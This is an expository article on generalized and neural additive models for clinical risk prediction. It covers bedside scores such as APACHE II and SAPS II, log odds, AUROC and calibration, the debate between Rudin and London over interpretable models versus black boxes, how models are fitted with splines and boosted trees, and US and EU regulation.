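# Generalized and neural additive models for clinical risk prediction

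## Clinical risk models and the additive form

A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each input and makes a prediction by adding up one value from each curve. In medicine, the inputs are facts about a patient, such as age or a blood test result, and the prediction is usually the probability of a bad outcome. Statisticians have fitted GAMs since the 1980s. In the 2010s, computer scientists began to learn the curves with boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. Later they used small neural networks, one per input, and called this a neural additive model (NAM). They proposed these models for medicine because a doctor can look at the curves, whereas nobody can read a large tree ensemble or a deep network directly.

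### What a risk model is for

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. It mostly uses data that hospitals already keep in electronic health records: diagnoses, laboratory values, and vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fits additive models to a much-discussed dataset of 14,199 people with pneumonia. The dataset records 46 features for each person, from age and history of cancer to blood acidity and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The model estimates a patient's probability of death to inform the decision whether to admit them or treat them at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and for low-risk patients it is also safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

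Turning a predicted probability into a decision requires a cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to do the more extensive operation when the risk is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%.

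### Bedside scores already add

Doctors were adding up risk scores on paper long before anyone proposed using machine learning. *APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) presents a score for intensive care that adds points for 12 routine measurements, age and previous health. The score runs from 0 to 71, and in 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals a higher score was associated with a higher risk of death. In the point table in the Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*, a temperature between 36 and 38.4 °C adds no points, 41 °C or more adds 4, and very low temperatures also add points. Age 75 or over adds 6. An 86-year-old with a temperature of 41.6 °C and nothing else wrong therefore scores 10.

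SAPS II, which Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993) introduced in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, has the same design with 17 variables and different weights. A *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version* table gives 18 points for age 80 or over and only 3 for a temperature of 39 °C or more, so a patient with both would get 21 points from them.

A point total is usually converted to a probability through the log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of −2.197. A risk of 50% means log odds of 0, and 90% means +2.197. Because log odds can take any value, a model can add contributions to them without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

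For SAPS II the conversion, as Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues (2005) restate it in *Mortality prediction using SAPS II*, is

log odds = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × log(score + 1).

A score of 60 gives log odds of 0.76, or a 68% risk of dying in hospital. According to *A comparison of severity of illness scoring systems* (1995), APACHE II also uses a logistic regression equation for this step and requires the patient's main diagnosis as well.

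### Ranking patients and getting the size right

A risk model can rank patients incorrectly, or rank them correctly but give inaccurate risk estimates. Researchers measure these failures separately.

Studies mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who does not. Suppose two patients who later die had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three survivors had 20%, 10% and 5%. In five of the six possible pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

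Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 40 do, the model is badly calibrated for those patients, however well it ranks them. AUROC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC unchanged at 0.91, although no woman would then come near the threshold for the larger operation.

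SAPS II had a milder problem in France. Le Gall and colleagues applied the original formula to patients admitted to 106 intensive care units in 1998 and 1999. The AUROC was good, at 0.858, but observed deaths were 84% of predicted deaths. (The paper's abstract has the direction of the error backwards; its results section and the ratio both show over-prediction.) Refitting the formula's three constants brought the ratio to 1.01. The AUROC did not change, because predicted risk still rises with the score and patients therefore stay in the same order. The predicted risk of death for a score of 60 fell from 68% to 52%. Refitting corrected the predictions only on average. Among patients admitted for a drug overdose, the new formula still predicted almost four times as many deaths as occurred.

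### From straight lines to curves

Logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, adds contributions in log odds with a fixed weight for each feature:

log(p/(1−p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₚxₚ

If x₁ is age, every extra year adds w₁, whether the patient is turning 30 or 90. A single weight does not suit body temperature, because very high and very low values are both dangerous and a linear term can only rise or only fall. Point tables handle this by dividing measurements into ranges, but the score then jumps from one range to the next. On APACHE II, a heart rate that rises from 109 to 110 adds two points, while a further rise to 139 adds none. Using ranges also discards information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements in the pneumonia data with ranges that medical experts had drawn up, the AUROC of their additive model fell by about 0.01.

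Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, proposed the form that this literature still uses. They kept the addition and swapped each straight line for a smooth function whose shape comes from the data:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability p. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns one feature's value into a contribution. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the model adds these contributions. For a yes-or-no event, g is normally the log odds. With this link, the equation becomes logistic regression if every f is a straight line.

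Hastie and Tibshirani gave two reasons for adding terms in log odds rather than in probability. First, the sum always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Second, a population's background risk enters only through the constant b, which suits medical problems where that risk is already known and the question is what raises or lowers it.

Addition also let them avoid a problem with estimating risk from all the features at once. One could make such an estimate by averaging the outcomes of patients who resemble the new one, but with many features, hardly any patients are close on all of them, so the average has to include patients who are not very similar. Smoothing along one feature at a time avoids this, but it assumes that the contributions add.

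Their examples show that fitting curves can help, though the gain may be modest. In records of 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer, fitting curves for age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes raised the share of deviance explained (a counterpart of R²) from 7% to 13%, with about twice as many effective parameters. In 157 heart-transplant records, the estimated curve for age was roughly flat up to 45 and then rose steeply. A quadratic, the usual way to add a bend to a regression, showed risk falling first and then rising. The fall may only reflect the shape of a parabola, although the data could not distinguish the two fits.

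### Centring, and what a plot shows

The equation does not determine the height of each curve, because adding 5 to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the temperature curve leaves every prediction unchanged. The convention is to centre each curve by subtracting its average over the training patients. Each feature's average contribution is then zero, and b sets the overall level.

A plot of a feature's contribution shows the feature on the horizontal axis and the contribution, in log odds, on the vertical axis. A positive contribution raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, then rises, crossing zero at around 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Zero marks the average contribution among these patients, most of whom were between 60 and 90, so the crossing is not the age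 at which pneumonia becomes dangerous. In a younger population, the same curve would sit higher.

Good plots also show the uncertainty in the curve and how many patients it is based on. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model 100 times on resampled data, drew error bars one standard deviation either way, and showed the number of patients at each age under the age curve. Predicted risk dips above age 100, but there are very few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide, so they concluded that the dip was probably due to overfitting. A yes-or-no feature needs only two heights instead of a curve.

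### One patient by hand

Take a starting risk of 10%, close to the death rate in the pneumonia data, and call that the average patient. The log odds are −2.197. Now make the patient 86 years old, which adds 0.35, and give them a fever above 41.5 °C, which in this model adds a full point or more; call it 1.0. The total is

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.847

To return to a probability, compute 1/(1 + exp(0.847)), which is 0.30. Two numbers read off two curves have tripled the risk.

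| Patient | Log odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Average, with the fever | −1.197 | 23.2% |
| Aged 86 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Aged 86, with the fever | −0.847 | 30.0% |

The fever adds 1.0 to the log-odds in both pairs of rows. In probability, it adds about 13 percentage points for the average patient and about 16 for the 86-year-old. It would add 23 for someone already at 50%. A reader therefore cannot convert "+1.0" on a plot into extra deaths per hundred patients without knowing the patient's starting risk.

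Caruana and colleagues set the constant so that the average predicted probability equals the observed death rate, and they add that a model without its curves would predict that same rate for everyone. With log odds, these cannot both hold exactly. If half the patients had contributions totalling +2 and half −2, a constant of −2.197, the log odds of 10%, would give them risks of 45% and 1.5%, which average 23%. A fitted constant in a population with mostly low risks therefore lies below the log odds of the average risk. Calling 10% "the average patient" is a simplification, though it is fine for arithmetic.

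The table also rests on a stronger assumption, that a fever adds the same log odds at age 86 as at age 30. When the effect of one feature depends on another, the two features interact, and a plain GAM cannot represent this. A GA2M adds a limited number of two-feature terms, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. The pneumonia GA2M includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. In the term for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest.

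### Glass boxes and black boxes

A GAM is a glass-box model, meaning that its plots and constant show the whole computation, and anyone could reproduce a prediction from them with a ruler and a calculator. A black-box model, such as a deep network or an ensemble of a thousand trees, is too complex to read this way. People usually try to understand a black box through a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. SHAP, a popular method, splits each prediction into a contribution from every feature, so its output can look much like a reading from a GAM. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing post hoc explanations from models that can be read directly, and warn that such an explanation may not reflect the inner workings of the model it describes. A GAM avoids this risk because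 it needs no separate explanation.

The curves show what the model computes, but they may not be right about patients. Caruana and colleagues cautioned that their curves rest on correlations, and that some would change if they added or removed a feature and retrained the model. One curve lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma. The age curve has a small jump at 67, with fairly tight error bars. The researchers suggested that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the jump, but they also listed overfitting and correlation with an unmeasured variable, and could not say which explanation was right.

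## The case for readable models in medicine and the case against requiring them

A black-box model that predicts slightly better than a GAM may identify a few more of the patients who will die. But with a GAM, a doctor can check what a prediction is based on. Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should give up any accuracy for that check, and whether they would have to.

### Rudin's argument

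Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the common practice of training a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life, then adding a post hoc explanation. Such an explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the black box on every case, nobody would need the black box, so it must differ on some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation for any case.

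A model fitted to imitate another can match its predictions and still explain them wrongly, by using variables that the original does not use. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

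Rudin also argues that people who make serious decisions often know something that the database lacks, and that to allow for it they need to know which factors the model already includes. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Long forms also lead to more errors. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 16% for a 17-variable score such as SAPS II. These two problems have little to do with opacity, though. A GAM with 130 inputs would be just as prone to typing errors, and a published list of inputs would show a judge what was missing even if the model were a deep network.

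Rudin says that readable models usually do not predict much worse than black boxes on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure rather than raw pixels or sound. If they did, the argument for using them would be weak. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from being able to read the results and so correct the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. An additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes.

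Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. Limited data usually allow many different models that predict about equally well, a collection called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical datasets. The argument does not favour GAMs in particular, since the readable model might be a short list of rules or a point score.

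Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), restates the rule to require deployers to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. It would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

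### What a SHAP value leaves out

The 90% argument applies better to imitation models than to SHAP. A patient's SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction, so the total is never wrong. However, they do not show how the model combined the features.

Suppose a black box adds 2 to the log odds of patients who are both old and feverish, and nothing for anyone else. Half the patients are old, half have a fever, and the two are unrelated, so the model adds 0.5 on average. SHAP calculates each feature's share by revealing the features one at a time, recording how the expected prediction changes, and averaging these changes over all possible orders.

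| Patient | Model adds | Difference from average | SHAP value for age | SHAP value for fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with fever | 2 | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Old, no fever | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The two patients are the same age, yet age's contribution is 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other. In a GAM, age would contribute the same amount for both, because both values come from one curve. If the first patient's fever went away, the black box's output would fall by 2, which nobody could work out from that patient's two values of 0.75. With a GAM, a reader could find the change by subtracting one height on the fever plot from the other.

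*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* grants that these explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve users' working understanding of it, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions. Experiments can settle the claim about team accuracy.

### Faults that nobody was looking for

Caruana's case against black boxes holds even if explanations of them are faithful. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a neural network from the mid-1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was the team's most accurate model, but they decided not to use it on patients because a simpler rule-based model trained on the same records had learned a misleading pattern about asthma, and the network had presumably learned it too.

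The team could have tried to correct the network for asthma and then put it into use. But years later, a GAM fitted to the same data showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rules had missed. Caruana believes the network had learned these too. If so, the corrected network would have had two other faults that nobody knew about.

Testing the network on held-out patients could not have exposed these patterns, because they were real in the records and helped the network predict deaths among the test patients too. They became dangerous only because the network was meant to help decide who could safely be treated at home. The affected patients probably survived more often because they got faster and more intensive care, and sending them home would have taken that care away. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the same patterns.

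The strongest argument for glass-box models in medicine is that a reader can find errors in them that ordinary accuracy tests are bound to miss. But the reader has to notice that a curve is odd, so a fault that looks medically plausible would get through.

### The case for tested accuracy

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) uses "reliabilism" for the view that accuracy matters more than explainability, and cites the philosopher Alex London as one of its defenders. The view is based on the principle that medicine should judge predictive models by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions.

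London points out that those interventions often work even though no one can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has been a standard mood stabiliser for half a century, but why it works is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths.

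A doctor's own judgement is opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in the clinical trials, the doctor weighs age, other illnesses and past experience in a way that nobody else can inspect. London concludes that choosing a simpler model over a more accurate black box exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of some compensating benefit.

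London wants more testing than most models get. Regulators would approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would check it on several datasets, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it while it is in use.

London also responds to the pneumonia story, arguing that the network correctly estimated who would die given ordinary care. The team wanted to know who would die without it, but they could not learn this from the records for any patient, with or without asthma, because hospitals had treated them all. Considering what the data can support would have revealed the problem for every feature at once, including those whose curves look sensible. A readable model might make matters worse by leading people to treat its associations as causes they can act on.

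Doctors and medical researchers have reached similar conclusions from the failures of explanation methods. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation (external meaning on patients from elsewhere) and caution against requiring explainability. However, *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using explanations behind the scenes to audit systems and catch their flaws.

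*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read an explanation as causal, so they may trust a model because it confirms what they believed, or reject a good one because it conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which test whether using a model improves decisions.

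### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The evidence for aspirin differs in kind from the evidence for most risk models. In a randomised drug trial, some patients receive the drug and others do not, and researchers compare their outcomes. Validating a risk model usually means comparing its predictions with outcomes in old records. This tests how well the model forecasts under past care, and the pneumonia network would have passed. A prospective trial of the kind London recommends could catch the problem, but a model that has not had one is not justified in the same way as aspirin. Models also transfer to new settings less reliably than drugs do. SAPS II needed new constants before its predicted deaths matched the actual number in French hospitals.

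Others doubt that validation is enough even in principle. *On the justified use of AI decision support in evidence-based medicine* argues that clinicians need to know why a system produced its output, and that an output alone cannot tell them what to do. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the "lethal prejudice" charge by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, in which case the black box would go unused and its extra accuracy would help nobody. Blackman's 2025 review of the published arguments finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for unexplainable medical AI as a whole.

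Rudin's position is hardest to defend when a black box really does perform better. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five physiological variables with a clear rationale and catches 75% of arrests. The other uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret, and catches 85%. The example leaves out false alarms, which matter because staff could make the simple model catch 85% as well by lowering its alarm threshold. If both models give the same number of false alarms, the black box could catch ten more of every hundred arrests. The paper first responds that such gaps often come from too little effort spent on the interpretable model. That may be true, but it only makes such cases rarer. If the gap remains after a serious effort, Rudin's proposed rule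 would itself allow the black box.

### Which objections reach a GAM

Much of the criticism of "explainable AI" does not apply to GAMs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) review the common complaints in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The first, as described in the paper's 2022 preprint, is that explanation techniques can be unreliable, because noise or deliberate manipulation can distort their results and those that approximate a black box may not match what it does. A GAM has no separate explanation that could differ from the model. Someone can therefore accept everything Ghassemi and colleagues say about current tools and still want a GAM. Rudin shares their distrust of post hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion about what to build.

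London's objections apply to GAMs. If a GAM predicts worse than a black-box model, patients are worse off. If readers interpret its curves as causal effects, seeing the curves clearly may only make them more confident in the mistake. A GAM also needs external validation as much as any black-box model does.

How readable a GAM is also depends on its size. Rudin recommends sparse models for structured data, on the grounds that people can handle only about seven things at once. The pneumonia GA2M has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. A doctor can read any one of these plots, but nobody can hold all 56 in mind. *No silver bullet* argues that even with decision trees and rule lists, people cannot reliably find a correct and minimal reason for a prediction by inspection, so a program should compute it. The same applies to a GAM. A doctor might ask, for example, which few features are enough to keep a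 patient's risk above 10%, whatever the other values are. Answering requires adding up the lowest points of all the other curves, which a computer can do instantly but a person cannot do by glancing at the plots.

### A boosted-tree model called interpretable

Many medical papers now use "interpretable" for any model that comes with an explanation. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from 9,786 intensive-care stays in Mannheim, Germany. Once a day, it estimates the patient's risk of dying within 48 hours. The model was built with LightGBM, a program that fits sums of many decision trees, and uses 131 features on the first day and 248 on later days. On held-out stays, its AUROC was 0.886, compared with 0.773 for a score based on SAPS II. On MIMIC-IV, a public dataset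 from a Boston hospital, its AUROC was 0.859.

By Rudin's definition this model is a black box. The paper bases its claim of interpretability on SHAP values, which the team used to rank the features and track changes from day to day. For one patient who died, they subtracted each day's SHAP values from the next day's. The values for features related to breathing, such as oxygen saturation, shifted first, followed by those for blood pressure and lactate. This is a reasonable summary of why the predicted risk rose, but it does not let anyone calculate the next patient's risk, as the curves of a GAM would. The methods section also presents the subtraction as a way to identify what was responsible for a patient's deterioration, but SHAP only shows what moved the model's estimate, which need not be what made the patient worse.

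The results do not show that the task needed a black box either. LightGBM beat SAPS II, but SAPS II uses far fewer variables, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well a readable model could do with all 131 variables. Britsch and colleagues also tried two linear methods and two other kinds of tree ensemble, and chose LightGBM for its AUROC, but they did not try a GAM.

*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* objects to calling models interpretable when they are only explained post hoc. It argues that black boxes take little effort to build and have attracted heavy investment, which gives people an incentive to market post hoc explanations as an alternative to interpretable modelling.

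### Readable models that stay secret

A model can be simple enough to read and still be hidden from the people it affects. Rudin therefore distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from those that their owners keep secret. COMPAS seems to be only the second kind, since its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) aims to let companies explain individual decisions truthfully without revealing the model. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. The statement is true and applies to this applicant, but it conceals that age made no difference. The method works on sets of rules, and the paper notes that sparse GAMs with step-shaped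 curves can be converted into that form.

In a hospital, this arrangement would remove much of a GAM's appeal. A doctor would receive a true reason for each prediction but would never see a whole curve. Inspecting the whole model exposed the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns, and here only the vendor could look for such faults.

### What US and EU law require

US law comes closest to requiring readability in its definition of a medical device. An amendment in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from that definition if it meets four conditions:

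1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

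The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced 2022 guidance that drew criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes.

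The FDA does not read the fourth condition as a demand for glass-box models, though it sounds like one. It recommends that developers state who the software is for and what inputs it needs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and its advice is the same for simple and complex software, proprietary or not. It does say that seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient helps a professional understand a recommendation. A GAM can easily show this, but the FDA accepts other approaches.

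Whether the FDA regulates risk-prediction software as a device depends more on urgency and inputs than on the form of the model. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 6 January version largely moved urgency there from the third condition. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The Mannheim model would probably count as a device too, because it predicts death within two days and uses repeated measurements, and so would a GAM built for the same job. Devices can still be sold, but they are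 subject to FDA oversight.

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include medical software that needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Freyer and colleagues (2024), in *BMC Medical Ethics*, read the Act as requiring medical decision support either to be explainable by design or to use post hoc methods. On that reading, LightGBM with SHAP values could qualify. The requirements do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year.

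Neither the US nor the EU requires a glass-box model. Rudin objected that European data-protection law refers to explanations without making clear whether they must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A rule that accepts post hoc methods has the same problem unless regulators set a standard for faithfulness.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure. London's charge of lethal prejudice holds only if black boxes are meaningfully more accurate than GAMs on patient records. If the gap is close to zero, a hospital loses little accuracy by choosing the GAM, and Rudin's rule does patients little harm. If the gap is large, Rudin's side would have to show that readability saves enough patients to make up for the lost accuracy.

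Caruana's argument depends on the curves being reliable. If an equally accurate GAM has a different curve for the same feature, a worrying dip may be only an artifact of fitting. The argument also depends on readers noticing faults and responding to them well. If doctors who see the curves make no better decisions than doctors who see only the predicted risk, the case for GAMs rests mostly on developers catching errors before a model is used in care.

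## Fitting the curves with splines and boosted trees

A program has to fit all the curves of a GAM together because features are often correlated. For example, older patients are more likely to have failing kidneys, so an age curve drawn by averaging outcomes at each age would include some of the harm done by kidney disease. In the 1980s statisticians dealt with this by backfitting, and boosted trees use a variation of it.

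### Backfitting

Backfitting improves one curve at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. Set b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature. From each patient's outcome, subtract b and the values of all the other curves. This leaves the part of the outcome that the rest of the model does not account for.
3. Smooth that remainder against the feature, and use the result as the feature's new curve.
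4. Recentre the curve so that it averages zero.
5. Move to the next feature. After the last one, start again, and stop when the curves hardly change.

Suppose a dataset of eight patients records whether each patient is old, whether they have a fever, and their length of stay, which is the outcome. Three young patients without a fever stay 2 days each, and one young patient with a fever stays 6 days. One old patient without a fever stays 4 days, and three old patients with a fever stay 8 days each. Being old therefore adds 2 days, and having a fever adds 4.

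The average stay is 5 days. For a yes-or-no feature, smoothing means averaging within each group. Old patients stay 7 days on average and young ones 3, so the first pass gives age contributions of +2 and −2. This 4-day difference is twice the correct one, because most of the old patients also have a fever. Holding age fixed, the program then gets +1.5 and −1.5 for fever. When it returns to age, the contributions shrink to ±1.25. The next updates raise fever to ±1.875 and lower age to ±1.06. Further passes approach the correct values, ±1 for age and ±2 for fever.

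A yes-or-no outcome such as death needs an extra step, because the program cannot subtract log odds from it. The program uses the current predictions to compute a numerical substitute for each outcome, runs the same procedure on the substitutes, and then recomputes them.

### Smoothing splines and what they miss

The smoothing in step 3 is usually done with a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join without kinks. A smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

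Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The sum measures how far the curve lies from the data. The integral measures how sharply the curve bends, since f″ is the rate at which its slope changes. The constant λ controls how heavily bending is penalized. When λ is near zero, the curve passes through every point and fits the noise, and as λ grows very large, the curve becomes a straight line. Software usually picks λ by estimating how well each candidate curve would predict patients left out of the fit.

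This penalty is very large for sudden changes. Suppose a curve is level, rises by a fixed amount, and is level again. The smallest possible penalty for the rise is proportional to 1/w³, where w is its width, so halving the width makes it eight times as large. A spline will therefore usually fit a jump as a slope.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from MIMIC-II, an older release of the Boston intensive-care data, using the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. Staff rarely measure it in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. A boosted-tree GAM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly that value. A spline GAM could not fit this drop. Its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients in that range, including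 those whose ratio was actually measured.

The fused lasso additive model instead penalizes the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values of a curve, so a rise of 1 adds the same penalty whether it happens in one step or in a hundred small ones. This model captured the drop at 332. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) argues more generally that assuming smoothness can reduce both accuracy and fidelity when the data contain jumps.

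Splines assume that risk changes smoothly, which is sensible for physiology. A patient's risk hardly changes between a temperature of 38.9 and 39.0 °C, and when few patients have a given value, a spline filters out noise that a more flexible method might reproduce. The assumption suits hospital records less well, because clinicians act on round-number cut-offs and software fills in missing values, both of which can make risk jump.

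### Boosting with one-cut trees

Boosting builds a curve from many small corrections. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) set out the general method, gradient boosting, in which each new piece of the model is a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The pieces are usually decision trees. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), Lou, Caruana and colleagues chose boosted shallow trees because an earlier comparison of ways to fit GAMs had found them the most accurate.

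The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of the open-source package InterpretML, is the best-known program of this kind. It builds each single-feature curve from trees that use only that feature. By default, each of these trees has one cut and two leaves, so it adds one value for patients below the cut and another for those above.

Suppose four patients have temperatures of 35, 37, 38 and 40 °C and stay in hospital for 13, 3, 2 and 14 days. The starting prediction is their average stay, 8 days. In each round the program tries all three possible cuts and keeps the one that most reduces the squared error. It then multiplies the resulting tree's values by the learning rate, here 0.5, and adds them to the prediction.

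| | 35 °C | 37 °C | 38 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 13 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Error at the start | +5 | −5 | −6 | +6 |
| Added in round 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Error after round 1 | +6 | −4 | −5 | +3 |
| Added in round 2 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Curve after round 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

In round 1 the best cut falls between 38 and 40 °C. The errors average −2 below it and +6 above it, and the program adds half of each average to its predictions. The 35 °C patient now has the largest error, so in round 2 the best cut falls between 35 and 37 °C. The two trees add up to a U-shape, which neither can represent alone. The total squared error falls from 122 to 86 after round 1 and to 50 after round 2.

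When the outcome is death, coded 1 for patients who died and 0 for survivors, the error is the outcome minus the predicted probability. A patient who died with a predicted risk of 10% has an error of 0.9, and a survivor with the same prediction has an error of −0.1. The model adds the trees' values to the log odds.

Real fits take much smaller steps. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page gives a default learning rate of 0.015 for classification and a limit of 50,000 rounds. The program normally stops long before that, when more rounds stop improving its predictions for the 15% of patients it holds out. Before fitting, it sorts each feature's values into at most 1,024 bins.

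Unlike most ensembles of thousands of trees, an EBM is easy to interpret because all the trees for one feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the program stores as a lookup table (InterpretML, *Explainable Boosting Machine*).

### Which of two similar features gets the credit

The original algorithm cycles through the features in a fixed order and fits one small tree to each. The order makes little difference because each step is small. If two features, A and B, are identical and each tree removes 1% of the remaining error, A is assigned 1% of the effect, B is assigned 1% of the remaining 99%, and so on. In the end, A has 50.25% of the effect and B has 49.75%. With a learning rate of 1, A would be assigned the whole effect on its first turn.

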